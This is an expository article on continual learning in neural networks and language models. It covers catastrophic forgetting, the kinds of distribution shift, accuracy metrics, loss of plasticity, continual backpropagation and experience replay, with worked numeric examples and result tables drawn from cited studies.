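# Continual learning and robustness to distribution shift in large neural models

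## What continual learning and distribution shift mean, and how they are measured

Continual learning is learning from a sequence of tasks or datasets while keeping what was learned earlier. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Both are old subjects in machine learning, but they matter more now that so much depends on large neural models, such as those behind chatbots and some robots. Developers train these models on very broad data at great cost, and the world keeps changing afterward. If a model is left unchanged, its inputs drift away from its training data, but further training can erase old abilities. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, a name that goes back to experiments on small networks in 1989.

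### Training a neural model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares them to knobs that change the output for a given input, and a learning algorithm uses data to find good settings for them.

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's current outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps that lower the loss. At each step, it computes the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

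For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts w × x for an input x, and uses the squared error as its loss. With w = 1, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, the prediction is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient raises w from 1 to 1.8, which changes the prediction to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. Training a large model applies the same kind of update to billions of weights at once, and calculates each update only from the examples in a small batch.

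Language models go through several stages of such training. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and their losses. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from books, websites and academic papers. The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions.

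Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset pairs instructions with example responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. The loss has the same form as in pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for them, instead of copying example answers. Training raises the probability of the outputs that earned more reward. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each output or action in a situation. For chatbots, the reward often comes from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. A common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much a single update can change the probability of a response.

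All of these stages change a probability distribution over outputs, and much of the research on forgetting needs a measure of how large the change is. The usual one is KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical, and becomes very large when Q gives almost no probability to something that P produces often. The order of P and Q matters. If P assigns "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and Q assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, then D(P‖Q) is 0.51 and D(Q‖P) is 0.37. A method that keeps an updated model close to the original therefore has to specify the order as well as the amount of divergence.

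### The assumption of one fixed distribution

Most supervised learning assumes that each example is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*). The distribution describes how likely each combination of input and correct answer is. If the assumption holds, the average loss on a large training set is a fair estimate of the loss on other examples from the distribution, much as a random poll estimates the opinion of a country. Developers can also hold back some examples as a test set and expect about the same accuracy when the model is in use.

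Continual learning violates the assumption during training, because the examples come in long runs, first from one task and then from the next. Under distribution shift, the assumption fails because the data the model is used on differs from its training data. Inputs or conditions that the training data did not cover are called out-of-distribution.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts into three kinds by what changes. Here, x is the input and y is the right answer, or label.

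In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning uses the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the image looks unlike anything in the training set.

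In label shift, the proportions of the labels, p(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. The standard example is diagnosis from symptoms. During an influenza epidemic, influenza causes the same symptoms as before, but a much larger share of patients with a cough have it. A model that learned the old proportions will diagnose it too rarely.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a translation system that is right in one region is wrong in another. For language models, the right answer often changes over time. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

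Distribution shift can occur without any change in the world. The textbook gives a firsthand example of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly, but it could do so using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The company's real patients would have been out-of-distribution from the first day.

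No method can handle every possible shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped but the pictures stayed the same, a system that sees only unlabelled pictures could not detect the change. Any claim of robustness therefore depends on an assumption about what will stay fixed. Concept shift is the hardest kind to correct without new labels.

### Fixed weights or new training

A frozen model has to cope with distribution shift using what it has already learned. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that does not know about software libraries released in March and repeats a mistake however often its user corrects it.

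Released frontier models normally keep fixed weights between versions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, describes a model's weights as frozen once it is deployed. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them, and its "memory" of past chats is a separate store of notes that the model can consult. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude model identifier from the 4.6 generation onward refers to one fixed snapshot, and a version with new weights gets a new identifier.

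Training a network only on new data leads to forgetting, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains, and even continued training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the cost. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical for frequent updates to large language models. Further training on a narrower dataset is cheaper, but Yang and colleagues describe how it can make a model forget one specialised domain as it adapts to the next, and lose general abilities as it specialises.

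Developers of a deployed system have to choose one of these approaches or combine them. For example, they can keep the model's weights fixed for some months, supply recent information through its input, and replace the weights at the next release.

Factories face the same choice with much smaller models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration shifted the data distribution while earlier ones stayed in operation, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

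### Stability, plasticity and three settings

The difficulty in continual learning is acquiring new abilities while keeping old ones. Stability is a model's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Methods that increase stability often reduce plasticity. For example, stopping training prevents forgetting but also prevents new learning. This is known as the stability–plasticity trade-off.

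How hard the problem is depends on what the model knows when it is tested. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings.

- **Task-incremental learning:** the model learns distinct tasks and always knows which one it faces. A musician who learns the piano and then the violin is never in doubt about which instrument is at hand.
- **Domain-incremental learning:** the problem stays the same but the conditions change, and the model may not know which conditions apply. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is an example.
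- **Class-incremental learning:** the number of categories grows, and the model must tell all of them apart. A network that first learns pianos and guitars, and later saxophones and violins, must then choose among all four.

A single dataset can be used to test all three. Researchers often split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. In the task-incremental version, the network is given the pair, such as zero and one, and has to pick the right digit from it. In the domain-incremental version, it classifies a digit as even or odd without being given the pair. In the class-incremental version, it chooses among all ten digits, although most pairs of digits never appeared in the same training task.

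In the task-incremental setting, a developer can avoid forgetting by keeping a separate network for each task. A continual-learning method is useful in this setting only if it improves on separate networks, either by using fewer resources or by letting one task help another. Fine-tuning a language model on a series of instructions often comes close to this setting, because the instruction identifies the task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato already allowed for task descriptions written as a paragraph of natural language.

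Many benchmarks also have sharp boundaries between tasks, which real data often lack. In task-free continual learning, the mixture of tasks changes gradually and old tasks can return, so methods that save a copy of the model or update a store of examples at each boundary have no obvious time to do so.

### The accuracy table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed using a table to record a model's performance over a sequence of tasks. After the model finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on all the tasks and adds the results as a new row. The following table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for three tasks.

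| Model tested after | Task one | Task two | Task three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task one | 90 | – | – |
| Task two | 70 | 88 | – |
| Task three | 60 | 80 | 92 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (60 + 80 + 92) / 3 = 77.3.

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones. For each task except the last, the change is the final accuracy minus the accuracy right after training on that task. If a model learns three tasks, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 60 on the first and from 88 to 80 on the second, backward transfer is ((60 − 90) + (80 − 88)) / 2 = −19. Negative values mean forgetting. Positive values mean that later training improved performance on earlier tasks, which rarely happens in neural networks. The average can hide differences between tasks, such as the 30-point and 8-point losses in this example.

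Forward transfer concerns the empty cells, which stand for tasks the model has not yet trained on. It is the model's accuracy on each task just before training on that task, minus the accuracy of a network with random weights, averaged across tasks. If the model scored 35 on task two and 40 on task three just before training on each, and a random network scored 10 on both, forward transfer would be (25 + 30) / 2 = 27.5. For a pretrained model, accuracy before the sequence begins is a more informative baseline, because a random network lacks the benefit of pretraining. Some researchers also count faster learning of later tasks as forward transfer.

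Backward transfer means little on its own, because a model that learns nothing has nothing to forget and scores zero, which indicates no forgetting. The final average is also ambiguous. Van de Ven and colleagues compare two models that both average 50 across two tasks. One scores 0 on the first task and 100 on the second because it forgot the first task. The other scores 100 and then 0 because it never learned the second.

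The missing number is the average learning accuracy, which is the accuracy on each task right after training on it, averaged over all tasks. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) reports it alongside the final average accuracy and the backward transfer. In the table, it is the mean of the diagonal, (90 + 88 + 92) / 3 = 90. With T tasks, the final average accuracy equals the average learning accuracy plus (T − 1)/T times the backward transfer, which here gives 90 + (2/3) × (−19) = 77.3.

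Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results show that networks can forget nothing and still not have learned their tasks well. They trained small networks on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When each task had its own network, with a twentieth of the hidden units of the shared network, backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 56% after one pass through each task's data and 67% after five. A single network trained on all the tasks in shuffled order reached 83% and 89%.

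Forgetting alone also exaggerates the advantage of less training for the single network trained on one task after another. Its backward transfer was −8 points with one pass per task and −40 with five. The relation between the three measures puts its learning accuracy at about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. Much of the difference in forgetting therefore arose because the network with more training had higher accuracy to lose, although its final average was also lower, at 43% against 53%.

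Comparisons of methods should also include memory and computing needs, because a method that stores every example and retrains on all of them can score well on accuracy while both grow with each task.

The basic measurement for distribution shift compares a model's accuracy on two test sets, one that resembles the training data and one from the new conditions. A classifier that gets 90% of photographs right and 60% of cartoons has a gap of 30 percentage points. Like backward transfer, the gap can make a poor model look good. A classifier that guesses between cats and dogs gets about 50% on both sets and has almost no gap, so the accuracy under the new conditions has to be reported too.

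## Why training on new data erases old abilities

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it got every answer right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and kept testing it on the first set. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth.

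People also forget old material when they learn new material, but more slowly than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, its memory of the first list collapsed. Changing the number of units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights all failed to prevent this. The network did learn both lists when they were mixed in training, so it had enough capacity for both, and the loss came from the order of training.

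### How one task's gradient changes another task's loss

A network stores what it has learned in a single set of weights, and many different examples use the same weights. French traces both the strength and the weakness of neural networks to this sharing. It lets a network generalise from one example to similar ones, but it also means that training on one example can disturb the network's answers to others.

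The size of the disturbance follows from the gradients. Let A be the old task and B the new one, with losses L_A and L_B and gradients g_A and g_B at the current weights. A training step on B with step size η changes the weights by −η g_B. For a small step, the loss on A then changes by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step on B also lowers the loss on A if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the gradients conflict and the dot product is negative. Training on a mixture of A and B limits the damage because the gradients from A's examples counter any rise in its loss. Sequential fine-tuning, where the model trains on one task after another without protection against forgetting, lacks this correction because it no longer includes A's examples.

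A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (0.5, 0.5). Task A is to answer the input (1, 1) with 1, which the model already does. Task B is to answer (1, 0) with 0, but the model answers 0.5. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0. It leaves w₂ at 0.5 because the second part of the input is 0, so w₂ has no influence on the answer. The model now solves B, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, and training on A and B together leads to them.

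The example also shows a limit of the formula. With squared error, A's loss and its gradient are both zero at the start, so the formula predicts no damage from the first step. But with a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls to 0.4 and A's loss rises to 0.01 because the loss curves upward around its minimum. From then on the gradients conflict. A's gradient is now (−0.2, −0.2) and B's is (0.8, 0), so their dot product is −0.16. The formula predicts that the next step will add 0.016 to A's loss, but curvature raises the increase to 0.022. Similarly, a well-trained network has a small gradient on old tasks when new training begins, so the first damage depends on how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the new updates.

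Interference also depends on how much the inputs overlap. If task B used the input (1, −1), whose dot product with A's input, (1, 1), is zero, training would raise one weight by as much as it lowered the other, so the answer to A would stay at 1. Many early remedies therefore tried to reduce the overlap between a network's internal representations. French developed a method that strengthened the most active hidden units for each input and weakened the rest, so that different inputs relied on different units. The method reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but such sparse representations can generalise less well.

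Depending on the network's design, overlap can also improve performance on old data instead of causing forgetting. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) describes a network with a different design from McCloskey and Cohen's that learned their same two sets of sums in order, with 2,000 training steps on each. Its loss on the first set kept falling while it trained on the second, which is called positive backward transfer.

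### Where large language models forget

Researchers can test which weight changes cause a large language model to forget by freezing some of its weights during further training. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) continued training pretrained models on new text, mainly Korean, while freezing one group of weights. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on older kinds of text, such as English and code, and checked how much of it each freeze prevented.

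A language model has one output embedding for each token in its vocabulary, a list of numbers that the model combines with its internal summary of the text so far to score how likely that token is to come next. Freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five settings, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed only 0.4–12.3%.

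The explanation concerns tokens that the new text rarely contains. At each position, training raises the score of the actual next token and lowers the scores of all others, in proportion to the probability the model gave them. A token that is common in English but absent from the Korean text gets a tiny downward push at every position and never an upward one. Such small pushes would do little under plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales the update for each weight:

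step = η × m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the gradient, √v is a running measure of its size, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. If a gradient always has the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size, and the weight moves by nearly the full step η even when the gradient is very small. For a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 83% of the full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.05%.

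Han and colleagues raised ε in this way for the output embeddings only. They tested eight settings, with models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In seven of them, the change removed 39.4–67.9% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. In the eighth, which used the smallest model, training collapsed at the learning rate they had selected. In two of six runs with a 410-million-parameter model, however, the change prevented little forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

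Where forgetting occurs in the network depends on the new data. Han and colleagues measured how much of the old text consisted of tokens that the new text seldom used. For the 410-million-parameter model, the share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 in units of loss. But when they fine-tuned two models from the same family on English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar tokens, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which make up much of the network's body, removed 28% and 40% but also reduced learning. Weights in the body hold both old and new abilities, so protecting them interferes with learning in a way that protecting the embeddings of unused tokens does not.

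### Capacity and learning rate

In the two-weight example, a solution to both tasks existed, but training did not find it. A model that has already used up its capacity may have no such solution. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store 2–4 bits per parameter. Developers use about 7–20 tokens of training text per parameter to get the best model for a given amount of training computation, but they may use as many as 60,000 for small models meant to be cheap to run.

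Marek and colleagues compared two small models before and after fine-tuning on Spanish. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. During fine-tuning, a penalty discouraged both models from changing their predictions on text they had generated earlier. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by losing English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost. They also pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, and the larger ones forgot less when fine-tuned.

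The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects forgetting even when a model has spare capacity. Lower rates during fine-tuning reduced forgetting in these experiments, but the models needed more steps to learn the new task. When the rate was already low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps and reduced forgetting only a little further. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting, possibly because it leads to weights that can change with less effect on the loss. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data, which KL divergence can measure.

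### Lost knowledge and lost access

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain the knowledge needed for the right one. French describes early experiments by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten. Relearning was often very fast, although later work found that some knowledge was more thoroughly lost.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on language models in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original 100,000 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps.

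To test whether the model still held the old facts, the researchers took copies from different points in training, briefly retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so a copy could answer them only if it had kept the facts. Accuracy after this retraining was close to 100% for the copy taken after the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy taken at the end of training. Without the retraining, accuracy at the end was about 20%.

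Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task. At the start of the last stage, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, and the first updates largely undid what the model had learned about answering the old ones. They saw a similar effect in a seven-billion-parameter chatbot. Fine-tuning on ten examples that changed its identity reduced its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%.

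In the biography experiment, freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods tested reached 22%. Freezing does not help with every kind of forgetting. When Han and colleagues froze the bottom layers of a model learning Korean, it learned less and forgot more. The old and new biography questions shared a vocabulary, whereas the Korean text left many English tokens unused, and the damage in the Korean model was at the output end of the network.

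Old answers can even return without retraining on old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on two groups of fictional people, with each group's answers, such as home towns, drawn from a separate list. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

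Their explanation again depends on overlap. All questions about home towns have similar wording, so their internal representations share a large component. A training step on a new fact moves the representation of an old fact in proportion to the overlap between them. At first, training on any of the new facts favours the same list of answers, so the old representations all shift in one direction and answers from the other list become less likely. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes individual facts. The model needs that part to get the new facts right, so further training reverses the shift, which also makes the old facts retrievable again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. Subtracting the common shift from the model's outputs removed the collapse and left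 only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model with about a billion parameters. When they trained it on random details about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed and then recovered, but recall did not recover when the new facts matched real products with their manufacturers. The type of product gives a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts.

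It is unclear how much of the forgetting in an ordinary training run is reversible. Han and colleagues also edited their models after training, removing a shared component of the drift in the output embeddings, but recovered less than 5% of the loss. They edited different weights and measured loss on general text instead of recall of known facts. Fast relearning, which researchers have also observed in robots, shows that a model has kept something useful, but the model still gives wrong answers until someone retrains or repairs it.

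### What size and pretraining prevent

Evidence that pretraining protects a network from forgetting dates from the early 1990s, soon after the problem was identified. French cites McRae and Hetherington, who pretrained networks on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. The networks had already captured the regularities of the domain, so new examples resembled old ones and required smaller changes.

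Large language models have far broader pretraining, and their size helps in the ways that Marek and colleagues measured, but they can still lose old abilities. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot with eight billion parameters on a series of eight tasks, its accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes dropped to zero before rebounding.

Short experiments can also understate forgetting in large models. Models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters forgot little in the Korean experiments, but they had trained on very little new text for their size. As the amount grew from 40 million to 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.24 to 0.31 in the smaller model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the larger. Han and colleagues describe forgetting at this scale as "deferred rather than absent". Size and pretraining reduce and slow forgetting, but long training, a high learning rate or an unfamiliar vocabulary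 can still cause it.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn. This loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting.

The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. It was then tested on 200 other images of the same two kinds before moving on to a new pair. The average difficulty stays the same throughout the series, so a fall in accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

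The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Some learning rates delayed the decline, but none of those tested prevented it.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. They added five classes at a time and kept training on all the earlier ones, so forgetting could not explain the result. The network was at first more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but less accurate after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

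The third experiment used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, did well until the first change and worse after each one. When friction stayed constant, performance still collapsed after improving for about three million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt.

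These networks changed internally in similar ways. Many units became dormant, meaning they were almost never active, and the rest became more alike. In many networks the weights also kept growing. A dormant unit typically receives almost no gradient, so ordinary training seldom revives it. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced the problem in many cases. Several popular techniques, including Adam, made it worse.

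### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual method for calculating gradients, and the new algorithm adds a slow replacement of little-used units. After each ordinary weight update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates the unit's utility, u. The new value is 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A low utility means that the unit has little influence on the next layer.
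2. It counts the units whose age exceeds a set threshold, multiplies this number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes one, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. It then subtracts one from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it does not immediately change the network's answers. Its utility is also zero, but the age threshold gives it time to become useful before the algorithm can replace it. Replacement is rare even in a wide layer. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 10⁻⁵, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates.

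Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. With a little L2 regularisation, it also kept the simulated ant walking. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for lasting plasticity, which also requires a random component. Their results only partly support this. L2 regularisation has no random component, but the network that used it kept improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

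### Plasticity in transformers

None of these networks was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, with feed-forward layers. In *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition transformer on a series of 200 tasks from CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy was 59.0%, 14.9% below that of a model they reset to random weights before each task. Training on earlier tasks had therefore made the model worse at learning new ones than if it had started from random weights.

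Continual backpropagation helped only marginally in this series. Sun and colleagues tested five versions of it on the feed-forward layers, and suggest that replacing individual units there is not enough because those layers and the attention layers depend on each other. Two methods that control the updates themselves did better. TRAC adjusts the step size during training. ARROW, which Sun and colleagues developed, weakens updates in directions that recent gradients have used heavily and strengthens the rest. The table below gives average accuracy, in per cent, on two shorter series.

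| Method | 10 tasks | 25 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 57.2 | 70.9 |
| Continual backpropagation | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| TRAC | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| ARROW | 64.2 | 73.9 |

Each task has fewer classes in the longer series, so the two columns are not comparable with each other.

Richard Sutton, who co-invented continual backpropagation, is more optimistic. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. The published experiments support a narrower claim, because they measured plasticity and not forgetting. On the ImageNet tasks, Dohare and colleagues tested each network only on its current pair of classes, and on CIFAR-100 they never stopped training on the old classes. Continual backpropagation may limit damage to old skills by replacing the least useful units, but these results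 do not show that it prevents gradient interference in the remaining units.

It is also unclear whether loss of plasticity matters for large pretrained models. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that it may not appear over a small number of tasks, and they could not study large language models systematically because of the cost. A chatbot usually goes through only a few stages of training before its developer replaces it.

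Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. All the models eventually learned more slowly. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onward, while a model with 83 million parameters did not decline until the seventh. The largest first became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, by their measure. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the effect does not require abrupt changes of task.

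The decline was small and began later in larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula in which the number of training tokens before the decline begins scales with parameter count to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. Extrapolated to larger models, the formula predicts that the decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for seven billion. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models with one billion parameters were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no consistent effect at seven billion.

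The cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined three models, and the smallest, with 12 million parameters, lost the most plasticity. Yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, which is a reason to doubt that replacing such units would be enough to prevent the loss in language models.

Making a model larger may not be enough to prevent the problem either. The formula predicts that a seven-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at nine trillion training tokens. That is about 1,300 tokens per parameter, far below the 60,000 that Marek and colleagues cite for the most heavily trained small models. But this estimate extrapolates to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment, and it doesn't predict how severe the decline would become.

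## Mixing old data into new training

The most direct remedy for forgetting is experience replay, which means keeping some examples of the old tasks and continuing to train on them.

### The replay algorithm

A typical version for language models works as follows:

1. After training on a task, save a random sample of its examples in a store called the buffer. Each example is an input with its right answer or, for pretraining, a passage of text.
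2. Divide the buffer among the tasks. If its total size is fixed, every task gets an equal share, so a buffer of 1,000 examples holds 500 per task after two tasks and 100 after ten. Alternatively, keep a fixed percentage of each task's data and let the buffer grow.
3. At each step on the new task, fill part of the batch with new examples and the rest with random draws from the buffer. With a batch of 32 and a replay share of 25%, that means 24 new examples and 8 old ones.
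4. Compute the average loss over the batch and update the weights as usual.

With a replay share of p, training minimises (1 − p) × L_new + p × L_old on average. Some methods instead alternate, training on new data for a while and then on the buffer.

The earlier two-weight example shows why alternating between tasks works. Training on task B alone left the weights at (0, 0.5). Training on the stored example of task A then raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, at (0.25, 0.75). Returning to B gives (0, 0.75), and then A gives (0.125, 0.875). Each round halves the remaining distance to (0, 1), the only weights that solve both tasks. After ten rounds of A followed by B, the second weight is 0.9995. Training with smaller steps also leads to (0, 1).

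Buffer size determines how well the stored examples represent the old task, while replay frequency determines how far the weights can drift before gradients from those examples correct them. Frequent replay cannot fully make up for a small buffer, because the model may memorise the stored examples while getting worse at the rest of the old task.

### Continual pretraining

In continual pretraining, a developer resumes next-token training on a large new collection of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate during the original pretraining, and by the end it is too small for the model to learn new data efficiently.

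In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the learning rate again for the new data, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1% of steps, and then gradually lowered it. The models learned the new data better but forgot more of the old, so the researchers added replay, which mixes old data into the new training.

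One test of replay, or mixing old data into new training, used a model with 405 million parameters that had already trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. The model then trained on 200 billion more tokens, mainly German. That second total was fixed, so each replayed token replaced a German one.

| Training | Loss on old text | Loss on German |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before German | 2.17 | – |
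| No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% replay | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained from scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% old data removed more than half of the forgetting and barely worsened performance on German. With 25% old data, the average loss across the old text and German matched that of full retraining, with 200 billion tokens of training instead of 500 billion. However, the updated model was better at German and worse on the old text than the retrained one.

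A smaller shift needs less replay. When the new data was a more recent English collection, 5% replay cut the rise in loss on old text from 0.27 to 0.06. A model with 10 billion parameters gave similar results. With 5% replay, it reached a loss of 1.79 on old text and 2.00 on new text, compared with 1.72 and 2.02 for a model retrained on twice as many tokens.

Replay is now common in continual pretraining. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing in 5–15% of earlier data consistently preserves general abilities, although the best share varies. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 30% when it trained one of its models on another six trillion tokens.

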